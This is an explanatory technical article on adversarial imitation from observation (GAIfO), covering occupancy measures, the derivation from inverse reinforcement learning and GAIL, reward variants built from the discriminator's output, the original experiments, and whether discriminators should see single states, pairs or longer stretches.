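# Adversarial imitation from observation with state-transition discriminators

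## What is adversarial imitation from observation?

Adversarial imitation from observation trains an agent, usually a robot or a simulated character, to behave like an expert, using recordings of the expert's states but not its actions. Two neural networks are trained against each other. One, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the expert's state transitions from the agent's. The other, the agent's policy, earns reward for transitions that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. The best-known version, generative adversarial imitation from observation (GAIfO), dates from 2018.

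Humanoid walking is a typical use. In *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, Choi, Kim and Kim (2026) trained a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 motorised joints, partly on 127 motion-capture clips of people walking. Motion capture records a performer's pose many times a second but not the muscle forces, which would be of little use to a robot with electric motors and a different distribution of weight. The robot therefore has to find its own motor commands. During training in simulation, a discriminator compared pairs of successive poses from the clips with pairs from the robot, and its output made up a tenth of the reward. The rest came from the walking task, chiefly from following a commanded velocity and staying upright. The physical robot then walked using the trained policies. The discriminator in *DAMP* (2026), another paper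 on humanoid walking, takes the same kind of input.

### States, actions and occupancies

A *state* describes the agent and its surroundings at one moment. For a walking robot, it might include the joint angles, the joint speeds and the tilt of the body. An *action* is what the agent does next. For the G1, it is a target position for each of the 29 joints, sent 50 times a second. The *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the rule, possibly random, that the agent uses to choose an action $a$ in state $s$. The *transition dynamics* $P(s' \mid s, a)$ give the probability of each next state $s'$ after that action. These probabilities depend on the physics of the body and its surroundings, so a knee may not reach the target angle the policy sets.

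In *reinforcement learning*, the agent also receives a number called the reward at every step, and it improves its policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Later rewards usually count for less. With a *discount* $\gamma$ just below 1, a reward $t$ steps away has weight $\gamma^t$, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward 100 steps away counts about 0.37 times as much as an immediate one.

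A reward that produces natural movement is hard to write. In *Learning human behaviors from motion capture by adversarial imitation*, Merel, Tassa and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated humanoid for moving forward, and it learned to skip sideways unnaturally. Imitation learning uses demonstrations instead of a hand-written reward.

Comparing the learner with the expert then takes some summary of everything a policy does. *Occupancy* is that summary: how often the policy produces something, with later steps discounted. Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Observation*, define it for states, for state-action pairs and for state transitions:

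$$\rho_\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \rho_\pi(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

$$\rho_\pi(s,s') = \sum_a \rho_\pi(s,a)\,P(s' \mid s,a)$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes each of them sum to 1. Some papers leave it out, which changes only the scale.

A toy example shows how state, transition and state-action occupancies differ. A token starts on a random square in a ring of three. One policy always moves it clockwise and another always moves it anticlockwise. Both spend a third of their time on each square, so they have the same state occupancy, but they share no transitions. If two different actions both move the token clockwise, a policy that always takes the first and one that always takes the second have the same transition occupancy but different state-action occupancies. A state-action occupancy therefore identifies the policy in every state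 the policy visits, while a transition occupancy may not.

### From inverse reinforcement learning to GAIL

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. It assumes the expert does well under some unknown reward, searches for a reward under which the expert outscores every other policy, and then trains the learner on it by ordinary reinforcement learning. The search has no unique answer because, as *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (Zare, Kebria and colleagues, 2023) points out, a single policy can be optimal for infinitely many rewards. A reward of zero everywhere, for instance, makes every policy optimal. A common remedy is the maximum-entropy rule, which chooses the most random policy that still accounts for the demonstrations. Many versions of inverse reinforcement learning are also slow because they run a full round of reinforcement learning for every candidate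 reward.

Ho and Ermon (2016) proved in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning returns a policy whose state-action occupancy is close to the expert's. How closeness is measured depends on how the search penalises candidate rewards, and with no penalty the match is exact. A learner can therefore match occupancies directly, without first recovering a reward. Exact matching is impractical because a finite recording contains almost none of the state-action pairs possible in a large environment, and a learner that matched it exactly could never visit any others. So Ho and Ermon needed a softer measure of difference, which they took from image generation.

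The source was the generative adversarial network of Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. One network, the generator, turns random noise into fake samples, for instance pictures of handwritten digits. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability that a given sample is real. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the two to counterfeiters and police, each side improving because the other does. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs

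$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)},$$

the share of real samples among all samples that look like $x$. Against this discriminator, the quantity that the generator minimises is, up to constants, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between real and generated data. That is a measure of difference between two distributions, zero when they are equal and $\ln 2$ when they do not overlap. At the optimum the fakes have the same distribution as the real data and $D$ is 1/2 everywhere.

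Generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, puts state-action pairs where the pictures were. The expert's pairs are the real data and the learner's pairs are the fakes. Writing $D(s,a)$ for the probability that a pair came from the expert, the objective is

$$\min_\pi \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[\log D(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}\big[\log\big(1 - D(s,a)\big)\big] - \lambda H(\pi),$$

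where $\rho_E$ is the expert's state-action occupancy, $H(\pi)$ measures how random the policy is, and $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how much that randomness counts. (Ho and Ermon label the classes the other way round, with $D$ near 1 for the learner. The formula here is their objective with the labels swapped.)

Training alternates between the two players:

1. The learner acts with its current policy and stores the state-action pairs that result.
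2. The discriminator takes a gradient step that raises $D$ on the expert's pairs and lowers it on the learner's.
3. The policy takes a step of reinforcement learning, with $-\log(1 - D(s,a))$ as the reward.

If the discriminator is optimal, a pair that the expert produces three times as often as the learner gets $D = 0.75$ and a reward of about 1.39. A pair that both produce equally often gets a reward of about 0.69, and a pair that the expert never produces gets 0. The reward for a pair therefore changes during training. As the learner comes to produce the first pair as often as the expert does, its reward falls toward 0.69.

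Step 3 of GAIL differs from image generation. An image generator can learn from gradients passed straight back through the discriminator. In GAIL, the states a policy reaches depend on the physics of the body it controls, which the algorithm does not know, so the policy has to learn by trial and error. Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation, which limits how far the policy may change in one step.

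GAIL was tested on nine simulated control tasks, with demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. On the harder locomotion tasks, it nearly always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the humanoid, it matched the expert at every amount of data tried, while simply copying the expert's actions never got past 60% of the expert's performance. GAIL needed few demonstrations, but it needed about as much interaction with the simulator as training the expert by reinforcement learning had taken.

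### Two other ways to do without actions

GAIL needs the expert's actions, which motion capture does not record. One solution is to infer them, as Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018) did in *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*. They had the learner try random actions and record the resulting transitions, then fitted an *inverse dynamics model* to this data. The model takes a transition $(s, s')$ and gives the probability that each action caused it. They used it to find the most likely action for each expert transition, then trained a policy by supervised learning to output that action in that state, which is called behavioral cloning. The learner can then run the cloned policy, refit the model on the new experience and clone again, repeatedly.

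This approach is fast because the random practice happens before any demonstration arrives and can serve for several tasks. On the simulated tasks of Torabi and colleagues, GAIL needed at least 40 times as many interactions to reach the same performance, even though it had access to the expert's actions. Like all behavioral cloning, the approach suffers from compounding error. The policy has trained only on states that the expert visited, so a small mistake takes it to a slightly unfamiliar state, where a larger mistake is more likely and it hasn't learned how to recover. Wrongly guessed actions add further mistakes. Some later methods address this with reinforcement learning. For example, *reinforced inverse dynamics modeling*, which *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation* (2019) describes, starts from an inverse model and improves it with a sparse reward.

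The other answer is to write down by hand what counts as resembling the demonstration, and to reward that. Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMimic*, took this route with great success. At every time step their reward compares the simulated character with the pose that the recording holds for that same moment:

$$r = 0.65\,r_{\text{pose}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{velocity}} + 0.15\,r_{\text{hands, feet}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{centre of mass}}$$

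Each term is 1 for a perfect match and falls off exponentially with the squared error. A character with one foot 10 cm out of place and everything else right scores 0.67 on the third term and 0.95 overall. The policy also receives a *phase* variable, which runs from 0 to 1 over the clip and indicates how far along the movement should be. Characters trained this way did cartwheels, backflips and spin kicks, and Peng and colleagues fairly remarked that adversarial imitation did not yet produce motion of the quality expected in computer animation.

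The main weakness is that the reward compares the learner with one particular pose at each moment, so a learner that walks perfectly but half a step late scores badly. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2019) raises this objection to a related family of methods, which measure the distance to the demonstration in a learned feature space, because they require every demonstration to reach the same point of the task at the same time. *DeepMimic* reduces the problem by scoring the character against whichever of several clips fits best, but the timing within each clip is still fixed. The weights and fall-off rates also have to be tuned by hand, and a measure that suits a backflip may not suit a robot arm.

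### How the discriminator lost sight of the actions

A discriminator compares whole collections of the learner's and demonstrator's behaviour, using a measure of similarity that it learns during training. It doesn't need guesses about the demonstrator's actions, and the learner doesn't have to match the demonstration step by step in time. The remaining question was whether a discriminator could work with states alone.

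In 2017, Merel and colleagues at DeepMind kept GAIL's loop but gave the discriminator only features of the state. They reasoned that if every joint has a motor and the physics is deterministic, two successive states determine the action between them, so the action adds no information. The action may even mislead the discriminator if the learner's body differs from the expert's, because the same command no longer has the same effect. Adding actions to the discriminator's input brought no benefit on a simulated two-legged walker. In another test, a three-link arm learned to imitate a two-link arm using a discriminator that received only the vector from the tip of the arm to the target.

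The main goal was to train a humanoid with 56 controlled joint angles to walk, using less than 30 seconds of recorded human walking. The first attempt gave the discriminator all the joint angles and failed. The arms moved jerkily, which Merel and colleagues attributed to noise in the recordings and a mismatch between the recorded motion and the simulated body. They then restricted the discriminator to the body's velocity and rotation and the positions of the hands, feet and head relative to the pelvis, and the gait improved dramatically. They judged the improvement by eye because they had no numerical measure of a humanlike walk, but the result still shows that the quality of imitation depends heavily on which features the discriminator receives.

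GAIfO followed in 2018. Torabi and colleagues objected that a distribution over single states does not determine a policy and that matching it may fail on cyclic tasks, as the token on the ring shows. (Merel and colleagues' features included velocities, which give some information about direction, so this limitation was smaller in practice than the ring suggests.) Torabi and colleagues instead gave the discriminator the pair $(s, s')$, so that it judges the effects of the learner's actions rather than the states the learner was in. They also supplied the theory that the earlier work had lacked by extending Ho and Ermon's argument from state-action occupancy to state-transition occupancy.

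## How does GAIfO turn state transitions into a reward?

GAIfO computes the reward for a transition as a simple function of the discriminator's output. Torabi and colleagues derived that function from inverse reinforcement learning, much as Ho and Ermon derived GAIL. The derivation shows that a successful learner matches the expert's distribution of state transitions.

### From a cost on transitions to a classifier

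The derivation uses costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, so a good transition has a low cost. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning looks for a cost $c(s,a)$ by comparing the learner's average cost with the expert's, which can't be computed without the expert's actions. Torabi and colleagues therefore defined the cost on transitions, $c(s,s')$, so that a recording of states is enough. They argued that the learner should affect its surroundings as the expert does, whatever actions it uses. They also expected a task's useful transitions to fill only a thin region in the space of all state pairs, in which case a cost on transitions can measure the learner's distance from that region.

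The inverse problem is to find the cost

$$\tilde c = \arg\max_{c}\; -\psi(c) + \Big(\min_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[c(s,s')]\Big) - \mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[c(s,s')],$$

where $\rho_\pi$ and $\rho_E$ are now the *transition* occupancies of the learner and the expert. For each candidate cost, the inner minimum is the average cost of whichever policy does best under it, and the last term subtracts the expert's average. If the expert's own policy is available to the learner, the difference is never above zero, and it equals zero when no policy beats the expert. Many costs achieve this, including zero everywhere, so the choice among them depends on the penalty $\psi(c)$, called the regularizer.

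A policy affects this problem only through its occupancy, because its average cost is $\sum_{s,s'} \rho_\pi(s,s')\,c(s,s')$. One can therefore search over achievable occupancies instead of policies. This helps because the achievable occupancies form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also achievable. Torabi (2021), in *Imitation Learning from Observation*, proves this from the known result for state-action occupancies, of which transition occupancies are fixed weighted sums. Convexity, together with the fact that the set is closed and bounded, allows the maximum over costs and the minimum over occupancies to change places without affecting the value. For a given occupancy, the remaining maximum over costs is

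$$\psi^*(\rho_\pi - \rho_E) = \max_c \sum_{s,s'} \big(\rho_\pi(s,s') - \rho_E(s,s')\big)\,c(s,s') - \psi(c).$$

Mathematicians call $\psi^*$ the convex conjugate of $\psi$. Here it acts as a measure of how far the learner's occupancy is from the expert's.

Torabi and colleagues' central result, Proposition 5.1, is that directly minimising $\psi^*(\rho_\pi - \rho_E)$ leads to the same transition occupancy as solving the inverse problem and then running reinforcement learning on the cost it returns. Ho and Ermon's shortcut for state-action pairs therefore also works for transitions.

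The proof has a harmless gap. It assumes that only one occupancy is best under the recovered cost, but policies with different occupancies may be equally good. In Ho and Ermon's proof, the entropy term guarantees a single best occupancy. Torabi and colleagues dropped the term to simplify the analysis, noting that Ho and Ermon had set it to zero in over 80% of their successful experiments. But without the entropy term or a penalty, a cost of zero everywhere solves the inverse problem, and reinforcement learning on that cost can return any policy. The proof still establishes that the occupancy closest to the expert's is among the best under the recovered cost. This is enough for GAIfO, which minimises the distance directly and never trains a policy on a finished cost.

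The choice of regularizer determines the distance. Torabi and colleagues took theirs from GAIL:

$$\psi(c) = \mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[-c - \log(1 - e^{c})\big] \quad \text{if } c < 0 \text{ everywhere, and } +\infty \text{ otherwise.}$$

The formula looks arbitrary until one substitutes $c = \log(1 - D)$. Every negative cost corresponds to exactly one number $D$ between 0 and 1, and costs of zero or more are forbidden, so choosing a cost is the same as choosing a function $D(s,s')$ with values between 0 and 1. The penalty becomes $\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[-\log(1-D) - \log D]$. Its first part cancels against the expert's average cost, and what remains is

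$$\min_\pi \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[\log D(s,s')\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}\big[\log\big(1 - D(s,s')\big)\big].$$

This is GAIL's objective with $(s,s')$ in place of $(s,a)$ and no entropy term. The substitution also gives the reward: if the cost of a transition is $\log(1-D)$, its reward is $-\log(1-D)$. (Torabi and colleagues write these formulas with $D$ near 1 for the learner. They appear here with the labels swapped.)

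### Many policies, one occupancy

Dividing a state-action occupancy $\rho(s,a)$ by its sum over all actions gives back the policy $\pi(a \mid s)$. The same operation on a transition occupancy gives only the probability of each next state,

$$\frac{\rho_\pi(s,s')}{\rho_\pi(s)} = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a),$$

and different policies can produce the same probabilities. This can happen even when no two actions have the same effect. Suppose that a token can step left, step right, or toss a fair coin to decide between the two. A policy that always tosses the coin has the same transition occupancy as one that chooses left half the time and right half the time. Their state-action occupancies have nothing in common. A joint with two opposed motors has a similar ambiguity, since equal pulls cancel whether they are weak or strong.

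The occupancy determines the policy in the states the policy visits only if different mixtures of actions always lead to different next-state probabilities. This holds in deterministic physics where every action leads to a different next state, which is the case Merel and colleagues had in mind when they left out actions.

Torabi and colleagues point out that their argument recovers an occupancy but may not recover the expert's policy. They accept this because they want the learner to reproduce the expert's effect on the environment, and policies with the same occupancy have the same effect, at least in the recorded states. Which of these policies the learner finds depends on its starting weights and the details of reinforcement learning. If the implementation includes an entropy term, that term favours the more random policies.

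### The best discriminator and what it measures

With the policy held fixed, the best discriminator has a simple formula. In theory, $D$ can take a separate value for each transition, so each can be optimised alone. A transition contributes

$$\rho_E(s,s')\log D + \rho_\pi(s,s')\log(1-D)$$

to the objective. The derivative with respect to $D$ is $\rho_E/D - \rho_\pi/(1-D)$, which is positive when $D$ is small and negative when $D$ is large. It is zero at

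$$D^*(s,s') = \frac{\rho_E(s,s')}{\rho_E(s,s') + \rho_\pi(s,s')}.$$

This is the formula that Goodfellow and colleagues found for images, with occupancies in place of image probabilities. The objective does not constrain $D$ on transitions that neither the expert nor the learner ever makes.

Putting $D^*$ back into the objective shows what the policy is minimising. Let $m = (\rho_E + \rho_\pi)/2$ be the average of the two occupancies, so that the denominator of $D^*$ is $2m$. The objective becomes

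$$\sum_{s,s'} \rho_E \log\frac{\rho_E}{2m} + \sum_{s,s'} \rho_\pi \log\frac{\rho_\pi}{2m}.$$

Each factor of 2 contributes $-\ln 2$, because each occupancy sums to 1. Together they give $-\ln 4$. The rest is a sum of two Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergences, $\mathrm{KL}(\rho_E \,\|\, m) + \mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi \,\|\, m)$, where $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum p \log(p/q)$. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is half of that sum, so

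$$\max_D\,(\text{objective}) = 2\,\mathrm{JS}(\rho_E, \rho_\pi) - \ln 4.$$

(Ho and Ermon define the Jensen-Shannon divergence without the factor of 1/2, so their version has no factor of 2.) The value is $-\ln 4 \approx -1.386$ when the occupancies match and 0 when they do not overlap.

In an example task with one step, an agent can move from the only starting state to successor A, B or C, and then the episode ends. The expert goes to A and B equally often and never to C. The learner currently goes to A half the time and to B and C a quarter of the time each.

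| Successor | Expert | Learner | $D^*$ | Reward $-\log(1-D^*)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.667 | 1.099 |
| C | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

For example, $D^* = 0.5/(0.5+0.25)$ for B. The average occupancy $m$ is (0.5, 0.375, 0.125), which gives KL divergences of 0.144 for the expert and 0.072 for the learner. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is half their sum, about 0.108, and the objective is $2 \times 0.108 - 1.386 \approx -1.171$.

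The learner earns more reward by going to B more often, preferably in place of C. If it shifts 0.05 of probability from C to B, the divergence falls to 0.082, and the reward for B under the new best discriminator falls from 1.099 to 0.981.

A learner that optimised fully against the old discriminator would go to B every time, since B has the highest reward. It would no longer visit A, so the divergence would rise to 0.216, twice its starting value. The rewards are valid only near the policy the discriminator was trained on, so training alternates between discriminator and policy updates, and each policy update has to be small.

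When the learner's transitions match the expert's perfectly, $D^*$ is 1/2 for both A and B, and both have a reward of 0.693. A new learner trained from scratch on this final reward could not learn from it which of the two the expert prefers. Its reward for C would depend on whatever the discriminator happened to output for a transition no longer in the data.

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that alternating in this way converges if the discriminator reaches its optimum each time and the generated distribution changes in small enough steps. The proof does not apply to neural networks because it relies on the divergence being convex in the distribution. A policy network can change its occupancy only through its weights, and the divergence is not convex in the weights.

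### The algorithm, line by line

GAIfO approximates this procedure with samples. In the listing that Torabi and colleagues give, again with the labels swapped, it has seven lines:

1. Initialise the policy network with random weights.
2. Initialise the discriminator network with random weights.
3. Load the expert's recorded states and form transitions from them.
4. Repeat lines 5 to 7 for as long as the policy improves.
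5. Run the policy and store the state transitions that result.
6. Update the discriminator to reduce the loss $-\big(\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[\log D(s,s')] + \mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[\log(1-D(s,s'))]\big)$.
7. Update the policy by trust region policy optimisation, with $-\log(1-D(s,s'))$ as the reward.

Lines 1 and 2 need no prior knowledge of the task. The networks are small, with two layers of 64 or 100 neurons in the original experiments. The data in line 3 can come from several recordings, which need not be aligned in time.

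Line 5 produced 1,000 time steps of experience per iteration in the original experiments. It has to run again after every policy update because the objective compares the expert with the *current* learner. Rerunning it also gives GAIfO an advantage over behavioral cloning. When the learner drifts away from the expert's states, those transitions enter the training data, and the learner can use the resulting low rewards to learn to return to them.

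The loss in line 6 is binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for a two-class classifier. Each update takes a few gradient steps and stops before the discriminator is optimal. Goodfellow and colleagues did the same when they trained their image networks, because full optimisation in every round would take too much computation and would lead to overfitting on a finite dataset. The discriminator therefore only approximates $D^*$, so the reward computed from it only approximates the one in the derivation.

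Line 7 uses the learner's own actions, which are known. Reinforcement learning makes actions that led to high total rewards more likely. A transition with a low reward can therefore be worthwhile if it leads to better ones, such as when a walker must take an awkward step to avoid a fall. The implementation also adds an entropy term that the theory leaves out.

The number of updates in lines 6 and 7 matters a great deal. Torabi lists the settings that worked best in an extensive search, which range from 1 to 10 discriminator updates and from 1 to 3 policy updates per iteration. They differ between tasks, and between different numbers of demonstrations on the same task. Someone who uses imitation because their task has no score would have trouble repeating this search.

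*Adversarial Imitation Learning from State-only Demonstrations* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2019), a short version of the paper, describes a discriminator that outputs values near 1 for the expert, but the printed loss trains it to output values near 1 for the learner. The printed reward matches the description, so a programmer who combined it with the printed loss would reward the learner for transitions that look least like the expert's. The printed reward is also an average over the expert's data, which the policy cannot influence. The listing in Torabi's thesis has neither problem.

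The method has changed little since then. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) starts from the same kind of discriminator and gives proximal policy optimisation, which also keeps policy updates small, as a typical choice for line 7.

### Three ways to turn the discriminator's output into a reward

The derivation gives the reward $-\log(1-D)$, but $\log D$ and the sum of the two, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, are also common. All three increase with $D$, so they rank transitions in the same order. They differ in sign and in how strongly they separate one transition from another.

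The comparison is easiest using the ratio $r = \rho_E/\rho_\pi$, which is how often the expert makes a transition divided by how often the learner does. For the best discriminator, $D/(1-D) = r$.

| Reward | In terms of $r$ | A | B | C | What the learner minimises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$ | $\log(1+r)$ | 0.693 | 1.099 | 0 | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
| $\log D$ | $-\log(1+1/r)$ | −0.693 | −0.405 | −∞ | $\mathrm{KL}(m \,\Vert\, \rho_E)$ |
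| Sum | $\log r$ | 0 | 0.693 | −∞ | $\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi \,\Vert\, \rho_E)$ |

The last column is correct up to constants if the discriminator is optimal and the policy takes small steps. A real discriminator never outputs exactly 0, so the infinite penalties for C become large negative numbers.

The reward $-\log(1-D)$ is never negative, and it varies most among transitions that the learner makes too rarely. The reward $\log D$ is never positive, and it varies most among transitions that the learner makes too often. Their sum treats the two cases symmetrically. It is positive when the expert makes the transition more often than the learner, negative when the learner makes it more often, and zero when both make it equally often. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) describes the three rewards this way for state-action pairs.

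The difference matters most early in training, when the discriminator easily distinguishes almost all of the learner's transitions from the expert's. Two poor transitions with $D = 0.001$ and $D = 0.01$ have rewards that differ by only 0.009 under $-\log(1-D)$ but by 2.3 under $\log D$, so $\log D$ gives the learner a much clearer signal of which is less bad. Goodfellow and colleagues similarly recommended training image generators on $\log D$ because it gives much stronger gradients at the start. Near $D = 1$, $\log D$ is almost flat and $-\log(1-D)$ is steep, so the sum of the two is steep at both ends.

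The sign of the reward also matters when an episode can end early. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that a reward that is never negative encourages the learner to prolong the episode, while one that is never positive encourages it to finish quickly, whatever the expert did.

The best large comparison of these rewards is *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), in which Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated tasks while varying dozens of design choices. After they corrected for the effect of episode length, the sum did best on all the tasks whose demonstrations came from a trained agent, and $\log D$ was only marginally worse. GAIL's $-\log(1-D)$ did worse on a humanoid task and on one in which a robot hand turns a pen. It did best with human demonstrations, but only two of the ten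 tasks had any, so that result is much less certain. The choice of reward often mattered less than how they normalised the observations. Their comparison covers adversarial imitation in general, including discriminators that receive actions.

There may be a better reward function than these three. Chirra and colleagues had a language model propose new reward functions of $r$, and kept those whose trained policies came closest to the expert's behaviour. The resulting function outperformed the standard ones overall on tasks not used in the search. They had no theoretical guarantee that training with it would converge, and they tested it with discriminators that received state-action pairs.

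### The original experiments

Torabi and colleagues tested GAIfO on four tasks in PyBullet, a physics simulator. In one, a cart has to balance two poles joined end to end. In another, a cart has to swing a hanging pole upright. In the other two, a one-legged robot (Hopper) and a two-legged robot (Walker2D) have to move forward without falling. For each task, the researchers trained an expert by reinforcement learning on the true reward, then recorded its states. The learner received 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 of these recordings. Scores are averages over ten trials, scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 1.

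They compared GAIfO with three other methods:

- GAIL, which had the expert's actions as well as its states.
- Behavioral cloning from observation, in the variant that does not refit its inverse dynamics model after seeing the demonstrations. It practised for 50,000 steps on the pole tasks and 500,000 on the two robots.
- Time-contrastive networks, which learn a representation in which moments close together in time have similar codes. The learner's reward depends on how close its code is to the demonstration's at the same time step.

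GAIfO performed about as well as the expert on both pole tasks. Its scores were similar to GAIL's on all four tasks, and with ten demonstrations it often learned at a similar speed. In most cases it scored much higher than the two other methods that work without actions. The main exception was balancing the double pole, where behavioral cloning from observation also did very well.

Time-contrastive networks did badly on every task. Torabi and colleagues suspected that the reward was tied too closely to timing, since a balanced pole only has to stay up and a hopping robot repeatedly passes through similar states. They attributed the failures of behavioral cloning to compounding error, since a robot that stumbles early never reaches the part of the task that requires walking. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments did not test them separately.

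With a single demonstration of the double pole, GAIfO did better than GAIL. Torabi and colleagues suggested that different actions sometimes have similar effects, so GAIL has the added problem of telling them apart. This too is a guess about one result. The broader finding that lacking the actions hurts performance very little on these tasks is better supported, although later papers report conflicting scores for GAIfO.

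The comparison with the other action-free methods is somewhat uneven. The search for good update counts covered GAIfO and GAIL, and the version of behavioral cloning tested does not learn from further practice. Even so, better settings probably would not have closed the whole gap on Hopper and Walker2D, because of compounding error.

Other experiments replaced the states with 64×64 greyscale images. A single image shows where a robot is but not how fast it is moving, so the policy received the last four frames and the discriminator received three consecutive ones. Both used convolutional networks. The tasks were Hopper, the two pole tasks, and Reacher, in which an arm has to touch a target. These experiments left out GAIL because its discriminator would have needed a new design to combine images with actions.

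GAIfO again beat both action-free methods by a large margin, but this time it performed worse than the expert. The expert had learned from exact joint angles and speeds, while GAIfO had only images. To find out how much of the gap came from using images, Torabi and colleagues trained another agent by reinforcement learning on the same kind of images with the true reward. GAIfO performed as well as that agent. Imitation therefore seems to have reduced performance only a little, and most of the gap probably came from the difficulty of controlling a body from images.

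In all of these experiments, with states and with images, the expert and the learner had the same body and transition dynamics. The learner could therefore make every transition in the recordings, and the expert's own policy was a perfect solution. If the bodies or dynamics differ, the smallest achievable divergence may be above zero, and the derivation does not guarantee that the policy achieving it behaves sensibly. Torabi left demonstrators with a different body to future work.

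## Should the discriminator see single states, pairs, longer stretches or images?

A discriminator can distinguish two agents only by differences that appear in its input. Suppose the ring from the earlier example now has four cells, the expert always steps clockwise and the learner always steps anticlockwise. Both visit every cell equally often, so if the discriminator receives one cell at a time, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0. Every step then gets the same reward of 0.693, which gives the learner no incentive to change direction. If the discriminator receives consecutive pairs of cells instead, the two agents have no pairs in common. The divergence is then ln 2, its maximum, and any clockwise step the learner tries looks like the expert's.

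The difference shrinks when the state includes velocity. If each state on the ring recorded the cell and the direction of travel, single states would separate the two walkers completely. For a robot whose state contains joint angles and joint speeds, one state predicts most of the next, because each joint will move by roughly its speed times the time step. The second state mainly adds the change in speed during the step, which reflects the forces from the motors and the ground.

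That remainder can still matter. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement*, ran GAIfO on six simulated tasks, once with pairs and once with single states. The states in these tasks include velocities. The scores are averages over 50 trials of the trained policies:

| Task | Pairs | Single states | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
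| CartPole | 198 | 200 | 200 |
| Pendulum | 980 | 952 | 1,000 |
| Double pendulum | 4,241 | 1,089 | 9,319 |
| Hopper | 1,021 | 1,023 | 3,646 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,955 | 2,897 | 5,989 |
| Ant | −1,415 | −5,062 | 5,747 |

The clearest result is on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, where pairs scored over a third more and the scores varied little between trials. The double pendulum result is less clear because the standard deviation with pairs was 4,526, larger than the mean, so some trials probably went almost perfectly and others failed. On Ant, a four-legged robot, pairs did less badly, but neither version learned the task.

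The tie on Hopper is weak evidence about single states because both versions failed there too. The task gives one point for every step the robot stays upright, for up to 1,000 steps, so a score near 1,020 probably means the robot learned to stand but hardly moved forward. Overall, the ablation favours pairs, but on the harder tasks most of its comparisons are between versions that both learned poorly.

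### Pairs that are further apart in time

Consecutive pairs make the learner copy the expert's speed as well as its direction. This is a problem if the learner takes longer or shorter steps than the expert. One remedy is to pair each state with a randomly chosen earlier one, without giving the discriminator the time between them.

A larger ring shows the effect. On a ring of 100 cells, let the expert move one cell clockwise per step, and compare it with a learner that walks the other way and with one that goes the right way at double speed. The divergences are:

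| Discriminator's input | Wrong direction | Double speed |
|---|---|---|
| One state | 0 | 0 |
| Two consecutive states | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Two states 1 to 10 steps apart | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Three consecutive states | 0.69 | 0.69 |

With random gaps, the expert moves 1 to 10 cells between the two states of a pair, and the fast learner moves 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20, so half of the learner's pairs could be the expert's. The direction is still obvious on the larger ring because no gap carries a walker far round it. On the ring of four, gaps of up to 10 steps can take each walker round more than twice, and the divergence between the two directions falls to 0.01. A gap that is long compared with a repeating movement, such as a stride, can therefore hide the order of the movement.

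Żołna, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforced Imitation in Heterogeneous Action Space*, tested random gaps with experts and learners that move differently. The agents had to reach a goal on a 13 by 13 grid without stepping on a trap. Each agent moved in one of four ways: in the four compass directions, like a chess king, like a chess knight, or in jumps of two cells in one direction and up to two in the other. Only the first two lead to neighbouring cells. The researchers combined every kind of expert with every kind of learner, giving 16 combinations on each of two types of map. In eight of these combinations, the expert and the learner had no move in common. The learner also received +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for failing, a reward too rare to learn from by itself.

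With consecutive pairs, the success rate in those eight combinations never exceeded 5%. The discriminator could identify the learner from a single move, however good its route. The reward may have lowered success further. Żołna and colleagues subtracted 0.69 from GAIL's reward so that a discriminator output of 1/2 would give zero. If $D$ is close to 0 on every move, the learner receives about −0.69 per move. With their discount of 0.9, stepping on a trap at once then scores higher (about −1.7) than walking to a goal five moves away (about −2.2).

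Żołna and colleagues tried two alternatives to consecutive pairs. The first paired each state with a random earlier one, and worked best when the two were at least three moves apart. The second averaged the discriminator's scores over all pairs containing a given state, after raising the lowest scores to the mean. They assumed that the discriminator recognised the lowest-scoring pairs by how the learner moves and not by a bad route. The two alternatives performed about equally well, and usually far better than consecutive pairs when the learner's moves differed from the expert's. When the moves were the same, the averaging method did about as well as consecutive pairs.

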